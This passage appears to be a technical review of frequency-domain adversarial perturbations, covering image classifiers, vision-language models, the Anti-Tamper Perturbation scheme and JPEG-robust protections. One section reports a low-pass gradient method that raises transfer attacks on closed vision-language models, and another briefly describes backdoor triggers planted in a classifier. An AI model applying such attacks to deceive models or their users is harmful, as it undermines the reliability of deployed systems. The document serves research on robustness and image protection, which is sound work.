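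Image size is the most obvious alternative explanation for the difference between datasets, but the number of pixels alone doesn't explain it. Maiya and colleagues shrank the TinyImageNet and ImageNet pictures, trained new networks on them, and report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes. Size could have mattered because "high" on CIFAR-10 and "low" on ImageNet could describe detail of the same size relative to the object. The fastest horizontal pattern in an 8×8 block completes 14 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. On a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, 14 cycles correspond to index 1, near the bottom of the scale.

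Maiya and colleagues go too far in claiming that the dataset alone determines which frequency band is vulnerable. Adversarial training moved the vulnerable band on CIFAR-10 from high to low without any change of dataset, and both of their architectures were convolutional. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that a perturbation's spectrum depends on the model's frequency bias as well as on the dataset. It reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sensitive to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations, a less one-sided result than Maiya and colleagues'.

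Each dataset also had its own network, so the training images and the attacked images changed together, and the experiments can't separate their effects. The distinction matters for current models, which usually use one pretrained image encoder for every kind of picture.

### A finer division with wavelet packets

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, divided the spectrum with wavelet packets. A pair of filters splits the image into a low-frequency half, a, and a high-frequency half, d. Splitting each half again gives four bands, and a third round gives eight, named aaa, daa and so on. For each band, they calculated the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images, where a lower value means a larger relative change. They used three datasets, four networks, and FGSM and PGD attacks.

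The first split seems to support the old belief, with an average similarity of 0.999 for the low-frequency half and 0.783 for the high-frequency half. After the third split, the lowest values are 0.647 for daa and 0.692 for dad. Zhang and colleagues interpret daa as the upper part of a low band, and in their abstract they place significant perturbations in the "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands". On this reading, dividing frequencies only into low and high hides the ones that matter most. In their conclusion, however, they place the perturbations in the lower part of the high bands.

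The published similarities suggest a mix-up in the order of the bands. A band's similarity should normally lie between those of its two parts. The band da has a similarity of 0.676, which lies between those of daa and dad. Under the paper's naming, its parts would instead be ada (0.899) and dda (0.851), which are both far higher. The first letter therefore almost certainly refers to the first split, which puts daa in the high-frequency half.

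After filtering, a wavelet transform keeps only every second sample, which reverses the order of the frequencies in the fast half. The part of that half labelled "low" therefore contains the finest detail. The average similarities below are arranged from slow to fast, with this reversal taken into account.

| | aaa | aad | add | ada | dda | ddd | dad | daa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

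The similarity falls at every step from low to high frequency. The finer decomposition shows a gradual decline instead of the apparent border between an untouched low half and a perturbed high half, so there is no longer evidence for a special band between them. A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies would produce this decline, because photographs have less energy at higher frequencies.

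Similarity also does not predict where an attack is most effective. Zhang and colleagues confined a query-based attack on a CIFAR-10 network to one band at a time. It succeeded on 95.5% of images in aaa, the lowest-frequency band, 82.2% in dad and 63.7% in daa. It also needed the fewest queries and the smallest perturbations in aaa. Using all three bands raised success to 99.5%, but the average perturbation was about 30% larger than with aaa alone.

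The strong result for the lowest-frequency band, even on CIFAR-10, is hard to reconcile with a vulnerability to high frequencies alone. It fits better with sensitivity to both low and high frequencies, although query-based and gradient-based attacks don't necessarily favour the same band.

### Captions and answers

Vision-language models respond in text to a picture paired with a question or instruction. An image encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors, which a language model processes along with the words. One model can therefore perform many tasks on the same picture, and each task may depend on different details.

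*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* compares two tasks on Qwen2-VL-7B, captioning images and rating how likely they are to be real. Its middle band is a narrow ring from 0.49 to 0.51 and its high band runs from 0.85 to 1, on a scale where 0 is the lowest frequency and 1 is the highest. The study excludes low frequencies because changes there were visible. Caption drift measures how far a caption's meaning moves from the original, with 0 meaning no change. The realism score is the model's own rating, from 0 to 10, of how likely a picture is to be real.

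| | No perturbation | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption drift, real photographs | | 0.168 | 0.133 |
| Caption drift, generated images | | 0.150 | 0.091 |
| Realism score, real photographs | 8.38 | 8.01 | 7.76 |
| Realism score, generated images | 6.59 | 6.61 | 6.87 |

Middle-frequency perturbations changed captions more, and high-frequency ones changed judgements of realism more. However, the search had selected the middle-band perturbations for their effect on captions and the high-band ones for their effect on realism scores, so each band would probably have had more effect on the task it was selected for even if the model were equally sensitive to both. A fair comparison would optimise perturbations in both bands for both tasks.

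Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison by adding random noise of equal strength at different frequencies. They first measured contrast sensitivity much as vision researchers do with people, by showing each model faint noise patterns and asking whether it could see them. The sensitivity curves differed widely, even within one model family. The correlation with the human curve was 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL but 0.31 for the 7-billion version.

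They then tested whether these curves predicted the errors two InternVL3 models made when classifying photographs. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequency the model detected best. The result covers only two models, and random noise is a much weaker test than an optimised perturbation. It still suggests that asking a model simple questions could reveal the frequency at which it is most vulnerable, although the wording of those questions also affected the curves.

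Tests with ordinary image damage give another reason not to assume that high frequencies matter most. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) applied 78 variations of blur, compression, brightness shifts and other damage to pictures and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer changed. They tested two Qwen3-VL models on questions about photographs (GQA) and computer-drawn shapes (CLEVR).

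| Model and questions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, CLEVR | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 8B, CLEVR | 1.32 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 2B, GQA | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 8B, GQA | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.20 |

A change of 1.50 multiplies or divides the probability by about 4.5, and a change of 0.20 by about 1.2. High-frequency damage had the smallest effect in three of the four cases, and middle-frequency damage always had more effect than low-frequency damage. The types of damage differed in strength, so some of the difference in effect may come from how much each type altered the picture.

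The wording of the question also mattered. With the 8-billion-parameter model, surrounding the same question with polite instructions reduced the variance of these changes by 70% to 81%. Bucarelli and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch contributes to the answer. They argue that longer wording spreads the attention pattern over more frequencies, while questions about local detail concentrate it in fewer. They predict the largest changes when the damage and the attention pattern occupy the same frequencies, but this overlap accounts for only 7% to 17% of the variation in their grouped results. The overlap measure also compares frequencies across a coarse grid of patches with frequencies across individual pixels, so the same band number covers much finer detail in the picture than in the attention pattern.

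### The encoder's own frequency profile

Measurements of pretrained encoders help answer the question that Maiya and colleagues' separate networks left open. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how three encoders divide their internal signals among frequency bands, layer by layer, on six benchmarks. Each encoder had nearly the same frequency profile on all six, even though the benchmarks' images had quite different spectra. The profiles differed clearly between encoders. Further training on pictures containing text changed the tested profile very little.

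A pretrained encoder's architecture and original training therefore seem to matter more than the images it currently receives. The training data could still have an effect, which is one way to read Maiya and colleagues' result. However, Cui and colleagues measured internal energy, and a band with little energy could still be easy to attack.

Patch size may contribute to these differences. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), blurring or shrinking test images made almost all models rely more on shape and less on texture. The effect was stronger in models with 14-pixel patches than in those with 32-pixel patches. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that small patches bias a model towards fine texture.

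High-frequency information also matters for some tasks. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removes the highest frequencies from the grid of image vectors inside the language model. This selectively harmed the model's ability to read text and charts in the design that feeds these vectors in alongside the words. The filter acts on differences between patches, so its "high" frequencies are much coarser than pixel-level detail.

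### Low-pass regularisation and transfer

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested whether weakening the high frequencies of the gradient helps perturbations transfer from openly available image encoders to commercial and open vision-language models. They multiplied each DCT coefficient of the gradient by

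φ(d) = (1 − d)^p

where d runs from 0 for the flat pattern to 1 for the finest one, and p sets the strength of the smoothing. At p = 1.5, a coefficient halfway along the scale keeps 35% of its size. At p = 3, it keeps 12.5%. The success rates below are averages over six models and 100 image pairs, with a pixel budget of 16/255.

| Smoothing | None | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 2.5 | p = 3 |
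|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 62.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 53.5% |

Moderate smoothing improved transfer, but strong smoothing made it worse than no smoothing. Two other gradual curves also helped, with success rates of 65.7% and 66.8%, so the gain doesn't depend on this formula. Yuan and colleagues report that repeated runs differ by up to two or three points, so the exact peak at 1.5 is less certain than the overall rise and fall.

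This is probably because the finest part of a gradient mostly reflects peculiarities of the source models, while the middle frequencies contain much of the information that other models share. Smoothing at p = 3 suppresses both. Sharma and colleagues' hard low-frequency mask, which did not improve transfer between undefended classifiers, may also have removed this shared information.

The benefit of smoothing also varied between target models. On 1,000 image pairs, it raised success from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. On Gemini 3 Flash, success was slightly higher without smoothing (53.1% versus 50.8%), a gap that could be chance. Yuan and colleagues caution that the gains depend on combining three source encoders, and that their method isn't designed for line drawings or text-heavy screenshots.

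### Which classifier findings still hold

Maiya and colleagues rejected the idea that image models are universally vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations, and later findings support them. Perturbing middle frequencies affects the captions and answers that newer models produce, and shifting perturbations moderately towards low frequencies can help them transfer. High-frequency changes can still influence judgements of whether a picture is real, but the weakness of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to such changes is a poor guide to how larger models behave.

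Their explanation needs more revision, because the frequencies a model responds to depend not only on the dataset but also on the encoder, its training and, in vision-language models, the task and the wording of the question. The datasets and models also differ too much to support a single recommended band. Someone designing a mask would need to measure how the intended target responds at the intended perturbation budget. For protective perturbations, that target is an image generator, and none of these experiments included one.

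## Making a mask hold exactly: Anti-Tamper Perturbation

Li and colleagues' Anti-Tamper Perturbation (ATP) uses a frequency mask to separate a protective perturbation from a hidden message in the same photograph. The message breaks when someone purifies the picture. ATP draws the mask at random, so the choice of frequencies does not help hide the changes. The mask must hold almost exactly, because protective energy that leaks into the message's coefficients can corrupt the message. The usual masked gradient step leaks too much energy into those coefficients.

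### Two signals in one photograph

Li and colleagues designed ATP for online services that generate pictures of a particular person. A user uploads a few photographs, and the service adjusts an image generator until an invented word such as "sks" stands for the person in them. DreamBooth is a common method for this. A forger can use such a service with photographs from someone else's social media page. If the forger purifies protected photographs first, ATP is meant to reveal the purification so that the service can refuse the request.

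The system works in five steps:

1. It applies a 16×16 block DCT to the picture. A 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 coefficients.
2. It draws a mask M, with a separate random entry for every coefficient. Each entry is a one with probability p, normally 0.5.
3. A neural network hides a 32-bit message in the coefficients where M is one.
4. PGD adds the protective perturbation to the coefficients where M is zero.
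5. When someone submits the picture, a second network reads the message. The service refuses the request if more than 3 of the 32 bits are wrong.

As a formula, the finished picture is

IDCT( M ⊙ A + (1 − M) ⊙ P )

where A contains the coefficients with the message and P those with the protective perturbation.

Each pixel in a DCT block contains part of both signals. Giving each signal its own pixels would be simpler, but a purifier might then find the protective pixels and treat only those. Changing a single pixel also generally alters every DCT coefficient in the block, which makes the message fragile, as intended. The mask does not depend on frequency because purifiers differ in the bands they alter. Resizing mainly affects high frequencies, while GridPure, a diffusion-based purifier, mainly affects low ones.

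If purification reduced the reading to random guesses, only about one picture in 780,000 would pass the threshold of three wrong bits. A photograph that never contained a message should fail just as reliably, so the service would also have to refuse unmarked photographs. Users who want the service to generate pictures of them would presumably need a version with the message but no protection. The message alone does little harm to the generated pictures. On portraits from CelebA-HQ, a face detector found no face in 10.8% of the pictures generated from such versions, compared with 9.8% for unmarked photographs and 63.4% with full ATP.

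### Why the usual update leaks

The protective mask, Mp, is the reverse of M, with ones where the protective perturbation may change a coefficient. The usual masked version of PGD is

I′ = Π( I + α · sgn( F⁻¹( Mp ⊙ F(∇) ) ) )

Here I is the picture, ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, and F and F⁻¹ are the block DCT and its inverse. The inner part filters the gradient correctly. The update then converts the filtered gradient back to pixel space, takes the sign of each value and applies the pixel budget. The last two steps don't preserve the frequency content.

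A row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect of the sign. Suppose the mask opens only index 1, the slowest cosine that isn't flat. The filtered gradient falls smoothly from positive values on the left to negative values on the right. Taking signs turns it into a square wave:

1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1

The DCT of this row is no longer confined to index 1.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
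|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0 | 2.56 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Share of energy | 0 | 82.1% | 0 | 10.1% | 0 | 4.5% | 0 | 3.2% |

About 18% of the energy has leaked into indices 3, 5 and 7, the faster cosines that form the sharp edge in the middle of the square wave. The loss is greater in two dimensions because the sign of the (1,1) pattern in an 8×8 block is the product of two square waves. Only 0.821², or 67%, of its energy stays at (1,1).

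ATP's mask lets about half the coefficients change instead of one, but a rough calculation gives a similar leakage. If the filtered gradient resembles normally distributed noise, its signs are the sum of a scaled copy of that gradient, with 2/π (64%) of the energy, and an error with the other 36%. The scaled copy stays within the mask. With a random mask, the error spreads almost evenly over all coefficients, so half of it, or 18% of the total energy, lands in the message's coefficients. These were supposed to stay fixed, but each changes by about 0.6α (root mean square), almost half the 1.3α change in a protective coefficient.

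The pixel budget causes more leakage once pixels start to reach it. In the earlier 2×2 example, clipping one pixel put 1/28 of the perturbation's energy, or 3.6%, into the forbidden checkerboard coefficient.

Other masked attacks have this problem too. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for masked attacks that also passes the gradient through the mask, then normalises and projects it in pixel space. With a limit on each pixel, this formula includes the same sign step. They criticise the mismatch between pixel limits and the structure of the transform. Their own attack instead limits a weighted total of overlapping local wave patterns.

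### The corrected update, line by line

Li and colleagues fix the leakage by taking signs and applying the budget to DCT coefficients instead of pixels. Their algorithm has five lines before it returns the picture:

1. **∇ ← ∂L/∂I.** Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel, as in ordinary PGD.
2. **∇freq ← Mp ⊙ F(∇).** Transform the gradient and set the forbidden entries to exactly zero.
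3. **∇ ← F⁻¹( α · sgn(∇freq) ).** Take the sign of each coefficient, multiply by the step size α and transform back. The sign of zero is zero, so forbidden coefficients don't move. Every open coefficient with a non-zero gradient moves by α.
4. **I′ ← I + ∇.** Add the step to the picture.
5. **I′ ← F⁻¹( Π( F(I′) ) ).** Transform the new picture, return any coefficient that is more than ε from its starting value to the nearest allowed value, and transform back.

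The order of lines 2 and 3 matters in practice because computer arithmetic leaves tiny errors after a transform. Taking the sign of an error of 0.00000001 would turn it into a full step. Multiplying by the mask immediately before taking signs prevents this.

As printed, the algorithm describes one step. Repeating it requires line 4 to add each step to the latest image, while line 5 still measures the change from the starting image. In ATP, the starting image already contains the message.

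In the eight-pixel example, the corrected step changes only the coefficient at index 1. With α = 2.83, the perturbation has the same length as the square wave:

1.39, 1.18, 0.79, 0.28, −0.28, −0.79, −1.18, −1.39

All of the energy is now at index 1, but the outer pixels change by more than 1, the limit that the square wave stayed within. Clipping them back to 1 would cause leakage again. Dividing the whole row by 1.39 would satisfy both the mask and the pixel limit, but would leave only 52% of the energy. Li and colleagues avoid this loss of energy by dropping the pixel limit, so their budget no longer directly limits how far a single pixel can change.

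### Other updates that respect the mask

Maiya and colleagues' L2 update, which limits the length of the whole step, also stays in the band because it only rescales the filtered gradient. Shrinking an overlong perturbation to fit an L2 budget keeps it in the band for the same reason. With an L2 limit, Kouni and colleagues' general formula stays in the band too, at least until the final clipping to valid pixel values.

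The L2 update moves each open coefficient in proportion to its gradient, while the ATP algorithm moves them all by the same amount. If two open coefficients have gradients of 10 and 1, the L2 update moves them by 0.995α and 0.0995α, and the ATP algorithm moves both by α. The ATP algorithm therefore puts as much energy into coefficients that barely affect the loss as into those that affect it strongly. Li and colleagues compare their algorithm only with the leaking version, so their results don't show which exact method would protect pictures better.

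Maiya and colleagues nevertheless kept the leaking sign step in their main experiments so that their method would work with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their final update formulas also apply the mask to the gradient before the DCT, which would remove pixels instead of frequencies, although an earlier formula in the paper has the correct order.

Another option, used by Sharma and colleagues, is to leave the optimiser unrestricted and mask its output. This removes any leakage from earlier sign steps, but clipping pixels back to their budget afterwards would reintroduce some.

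### Clipping to valid values and rounding

Even if an update stays exactly within the mask, saving the result as an ordinary image file can spread the perturbation to frequencies outside it, because pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255.

Suppose eight neighbouring pixels are almost white, at 253, and the perturbation is the slowest cosine (index 1) with an amplitude of 4 levels. The three leftmost pixels should rise by 3.9, 3.3 and 2.2 levels, but they can't go above 255, so each rises by only 2. The negative changes on the right are unaffected. About 7% of the remaining energy is now outside index 1, and roughly half of that is in index 0, which makes the row slightly darker. Scaling down the perturbation across the whole block until every pixel fits would avoid this leakage, because scaling keeps zero coefficients at zero.

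The ATP algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values within the valid range. Li and colleagues train the message network with a penalty that keeps its changes to the coefficients small, partly so that pixels stay in that range, but the protective perturbation has no equivalent penalty.

Rounding pixel values changes DCT coefficients at all frequencies, including those the mask forbids changing. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual procedure of optimising continuous pixel values and then rounding them to the nearest whole number. The error at each pixel is then between −0.5 and 0.5 levels, with a root mean square of about 0.29. Because the DCT preserves length, the errors in the coefficients also have a root mean square of about 0.29.

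Rounding matters mainly for weak perturbations. With a mask that closes half the coefficients, it would put about 0.2% of the energy into the closed ones if the perturbation changed pixels by 5 levels on average, but almost 4% if it changed them by 1 level. Truncation, which drops the decimals, is worse because it lowers pixels by half a level on average. This shifts the (0,0) coefficient of a 16×16 block by 8.

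Some methods limit the damage that rounding does to an attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* restores the attack's lost strength by searching for helpful changes to one pixel at a time. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide how to round each pixel value. Neither method is designed to preserve a mask, and changing one pixel by one level will generally disturb the forbidden coefficients.

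### A leakage ratio

*SRAP* measures the share of a perturbation's block-DCT energy that falls in high frequencies. Replacing its high-frequency mask with the set of forbidden coefficients gives a simple test of whether any mask has held:

leakage ratio = ‖(1 − Mp) ⊙ DCT(δ)‖² / ‖DCT(δ)‖²

Both squared lengths cover all blocks and colour channels. A ratio of 0 means the mask held exactly. The square wave has a ratio of 0.18.

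The test should use the finished file, after all clipping and rounding. The perturbation δ is that file minus the picture as it was before δ was added. For ATP's protective part, that picture already contains the message, so subtracting the original photograph instead would count the message as leakage. The DCT must use the same block size and alignment as the mask.

The ratio has to be compared with a baseline. A perturbation made without ATP's mask, with its energy spread evenly, would have a ratio of 0.5, so a ratio of 0.4 would mean that the mask had almost no effect. For frequency masks, an unmasked perturbation from the same attack is a better baseline than evenly spread noise. *SRAP*'s high-frequency mask selects 41 of the 64 coefficients in a block, or 64%, but an ordinary PGD perturbation had only 42% of its energy there.

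A plot of energy against frequency can also reveal leakage. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacks vision-language models with perturbations that it projects into a low or high band at every step. It then checks the bands with radial energy profiles, which show how much energy lies at each distance from zero frequency. These profiles suit a band that covers a range of frequencies, but they can't check a random mask like ATP's, which mixes open and forbidden coefficients at every distance.

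### Three checks of the corrected update

Li and colleagues first compared the usual and corrected updates in a simulation. They generated random gradients in the lowest-frequency 128 × 128 corner of a 512 × 512 DCT and took one step with each update. The corrected update changed coefficients only in that corner, while the usual update also changed coefficients outside it. The paper doesn't report a leakage ratio.

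The simulation tests only the sign step. Both the step size and the budget were 1, so neither update could exceed its budget in one step, and the projection changed nothing. Leakage from repeated projection would appear only in a longer run.

The second check used a real protective perturbation. Li and colleagues show the changes in one 16×16 block of coefficients next to that block's mask. They report that the perturbation "primarily affects" the open coefficients, which is weaker evidence than a ratio calculated over whole pictures.

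The third check measured the share of message bits that the second network misread after PGD had added the protection, without any purification. The protection method was Anti-DreamBooth, and the images came from two face datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. The table gives the results.

| Where the signals are | Mask | Update | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | Usual | 0.350 | 0.366 |
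| Pixels | Half | Usual | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Block DCT | None | Usual | 0.360 | 0.504 |
| Block DCT | Half | Usual | 0.0817 | 0.0798 |
| Block DCT | Half | Corrected | 0.00047 | 0.00078 |

Li and colleagues protected four pictures of each of 50 people, for a total of 6,400 message bits per dataset. On CelebA-HQ, the usual update therefore caused errors in 523 of these bits, and the corrected update caused errors in 3.

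With the usual update, an untouched picture had an average of 2.6 wrong bits out of 32, just below the limit of 3. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of untouched pictures would fail the check. Someone who submitted four of them would have about a 70% chance of being refused, since one failure is enough. With the corrected update, false alarms should be extremely rare.

The pixel mask has an error of about 0.04. The sign and the projection can't cause leakage between pixels, so some of this error must have another cause. Li and colleagues conclude that their network hides messages more accurately in DCT coefficients than in pixels.

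The message error measures leakage only indirectly, because the network that reads the message can tolerate small changes. Three of 6,400 bits were wrong, so the mask held well enough for ATP, but some leakage may have remained.

### Dividing the coefficients between message and protection

Raising p gives the message more coefficients and leaves fewer for protection. Li and colleagues tested three values of p with Anti-DreamBooth. The face-detection column gives the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face, so higher values mean stronger protection. Identity similarity compares the generated faces with the real person, and lower is better. Each cell lists the CelebA-HQ result first, then the VGGFace2 result.

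| Coefficients for the message | Wrong bits out of 6,400 | No face detected | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5, 20 | 64.0%, 91.4% | 0.38, 0.21 |
| 50% | 3, 5 | 52.1%, 81.9% | 0.46, 0.25 |
| 75% | 2, 8 | 22.3%, 70.6% | 0.58, 0.34 |

Protection clearly drops in both collections, partly because the perturbation has less energy. The budget applies to each coefficient, so a perturbation with 75% of the coefficients can have three times as much energy as one with 25%. A test at equal total energy would show how much the number of coefficients matters by itself.

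The benefit for the message is much less certain. Li and colleagues report that errors fall as the message gets more coefficients, but on CelebA-HQ they fall only from 5 wrong bits to 3 and then 2, and on VGGFace2 they rise again from 5 to 8. The only large improvement is on VGGFace2, when the message's share of the coefficients rises from 25% to 50%, which is enough to support the default of one half.

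Half the coefficients were enough to protect pictures that nobody purified. Li and colleagues combined ATP with four protective methods, and in all eight comparisons the face detector failed more often than with the original method. With a different text prompt, "a dslr portrait of sks person", it failed more often in only five of the eight. ATP's budgets also differed from those of the original methods, so the results show roughly comparable protection but don't isolate the effect of the mask.

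### Image quality and visibility

Li and colleagues judged the protected pictures with CLIP-IQAC, which computes a quality score for a picture of a person without comparing it to the original. Higher scores mean better quality.

| Protective method | CelebA-HQ, original method | CelebA-HQ, with ATP | VGGFace2, original method | VGGFace2, with ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
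| AdvDM | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| CAAT | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MetaCloak | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The scores improved for all four methods on CelebA-HQ, most for MetaCloak, a method built to survive purification. On VGGFace2, they improved for two methods and worsened for the other two, one only slightly. The protected faces also resembled the real person slightly less in three of the four VGGFace2 comparisons. Li and colleagues describe the effect on appearance as generally positive, which is accurate for CelebA-HQ but too generous for VGGFace2.

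These scores are weak evidence about visibility. The paper reports no PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or viewer ratings for the protected pictures. It also doesn't match the strength of the perturbations. For three of the four methods, the coefficient budget was 2.5 to 5 times as large on VGGFace2 as on CelebA-HQ, which may explain the poorer scores there.

The threshold model that Deng and Karam used gives a rough idea of how visible these budgets are. For 16×16 blocks, its lowest threshold is about 5.7 grey levels per coefficient, at their viewing distance and on a plain grey background. With Anti-DreamBooth, ATP's budget was 0.05 on CelebA-HQ and 0.25 on VGGFace2. Li and colleagues don't state the pixel scale, but the budgets are 6 and 32 grey levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and twice that if they run from 0 to 1. Changes to the most visible coefficients could therefore reach one to two times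 the threshold on CelebA-HQ and about six to eleven times on VGGFace2.

Skin and hair texture would hide part of the perturbation, and not every coefficient reaches its limit. But a random mask leaves about half the frequencies people see best open to perturbation, and the sign step changes these as much as the others. ATP could make the perturbation less visible without causing leakage by giving each coefficient its own limit, as Deng and Karam do.

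Li and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are hard to see at normal size but noticeable when enlarged, and they call this an unresolved problem. The threshold model predicts the same for the fine patterns in ATP's perturbation.

### Secrecy and the service's check

With ATP, all four protective methods achieved a 100% success rate against JPEG compression, resizing and GridPure. This rate counts every refused request as a success, so it shows that the service could detect these treatments but does not show that the protective perturbation survived them.

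An attacker who knows the mask can purify the protective coefficients without changing the message. Li and colleagues tested this by rounding DCT coefficients in pictures protected by MetaCloak with ATP.

| What the attacker knows | Share of wrong bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mask, but not the block size | 0.318 | The service detects the change |
| The block size, but not the mask | 0.504 | The service detects the change |
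| Both | | The picture passes the check, and protection succeeds only 33% of the time |

The method's security depends on keeping the mask secret. Li and colleagues argue that nobody could guess it, since a 512 × 512 colour picture has more than 2^786,000 possible masks with equal numbers of ones and zeros. Keeping the block size secret adds little security, because an attacker could try 8, 16 and 32.

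That number is reassuring only if guessing is the attacker's best option. An attacker could submit their own photograph for protection and compare the result with the original. The ATP algorithm changes protective coefficients in equal steps up to a fixed limit, but nothing constrains the message network to produce the same pattern. A few such pairs might therefore reveal the mask if the service used it for every picture. Using a new mask for each picture would prevent this, but the service would need a way to find the right one when the picture came back. Li and colleagues don't test this attack.

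The message also has no effect unless a service checks it. A forger can use a service that doesn't, or run the generator on their own computer. ATP then works only as an ordinary protective perturbation, which purification may remove. Li and colleagues argue that the computing power needed will deter many forgers. But in their timing, adjusting the generator with DreamBooth took less than six minutes on a server, so the main obstacle is access to suitable hardware. They suggest that a future version could make the message part of the protection, so that damaging it would spoil the generated picture without any check.

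## Surviving JPEG compression: DCT-Shield and MetaCloak-JPEG

Anti-Tamper Perturbation relies on a fragile message that compression breaks. Most protective perturbations must survive compression, because they only work if they are still present in the copy that a forger downloads. According to *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023), almost all social networks compress pictures with JPEG. JPEG saves space mainly by discarding detail that people barely notice, which is also where a perturbation is easiest to hide. Two recent methods address this conflict. DCT-Shield changes the numbers that JPEG stores, while MetaCloak-JPEG makes compression part of the optimisation.

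### How JPEG rounds a picture

An encoder, the software that writes a JPEG file, works in five stages:

1. It converts the red, green and blue values into a luminance channel, Y, which holds the brightness, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr.
2. It usually halves the width and height of the colour channels.
3. It subtracts 128 from every value, divides each channel into 8×8 blocks and applies the DCT to each block.
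4. It divides every coefficient by a quantisation step and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It packs these whole numbers into the file without further loss.

To display the picture, a decoder multiplies each whole number by its step, applies the inverse DCT and converts the channels back to red, green and blue. It can't recover what the rounding removed.

Each coefficient has its own step. In the JPEG standard, CCITT (1992), an international telecommunications body, gives an example table for luminance, based on experiments with the smallest changes people can see. Many programs adopted it, and FFmpeg's *jpegquanttables.c File Reference*, part of the documentation for a widely used video tool, lists the same values:

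| u \ v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| **1** | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| **2** | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| **3** | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| **4** | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| **5** | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| **6** | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
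| **7** | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The steps for colour are coarser still, with a value of 99 for 51 of the 64 coefficients.

The quality setting usually follows a convention that the standard doesn't define. Quality 50 uses the table as printed, 75 halves the steps, 90 divides them by five and 95 divides them by ten. Encoders round the results to whole numbers, so the step of 19 at (1,3) becomes 10 at quality 75, 4 at 90 and 2 at 95.

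### When a change survives

Suppose a coefficient in a photograph is 40 and its quantization step is 10. JPEG divides 40 by 10 and stores 4, which the decoder multiplies by 10 to restore 40. If a perturbation raises the coefficient to 44, the division gives 4.4, which JPEG rounds to 4, and the change disappears. If the perturbation raises it to 50, JPEG stores 5 and the whole change survives.

A second, coarser compression can erase this change too. With a step of 24, the values 40 and 50 become 1.67 and 2.08. Both round to 2, which the decoder restores as 48.

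The effect of rounding also depends on the coefficient's starting value. If the coefficient starts at 44, raising it by 4 gives 48. JPEG rounds 44 down to 40 and 48 up to 50, so the change grows from 4 to 10. If starting values are spread evenly between multiples of 10, a change of 4 becomes 10 in 40% of cases and otherwise disappears, so the average change is still 4. In that case, rounding makes the perturbation noisier without weakening it on average.

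High-frequency coefficients rarely have such an even spread. In most photographs they are close to zero and their steps are large, so JPEG removes any change smaller than half a step. The same applies to a picture already compressed with the same steps, because its coefficients start at exact multiples of those steps.

### Why the best-hidden changes disappear first

A pattern with an amplitude of 8 grey levels, added to a smooth block, has a coefficient of 32 at either (1,3) or (7,7). At quality 50, the step at (1,3) is 19, so 32/19 rounds to 2 and the decoder restores 38, which makes the pattern slightly stronger. The step at (7,7) is 99, so 32/99 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears.

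Before doubling, Deng and Karam's visibility thresholds for these coefficients are 3.16 and 34.4. The pattern that survives JPEG is therefore ten times its threshold, while the one that JPEG removes is just below its threshold.

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with patterns that trigger a fault planted in a classifier during training. After JPEG compression at qualities 50 to 85, a single-pixel checkerboard worked on fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10 images. A checkerboard with 2×2 squares worked on 53% to 98% at the highest strength tested, although it used five times as many altered training images.

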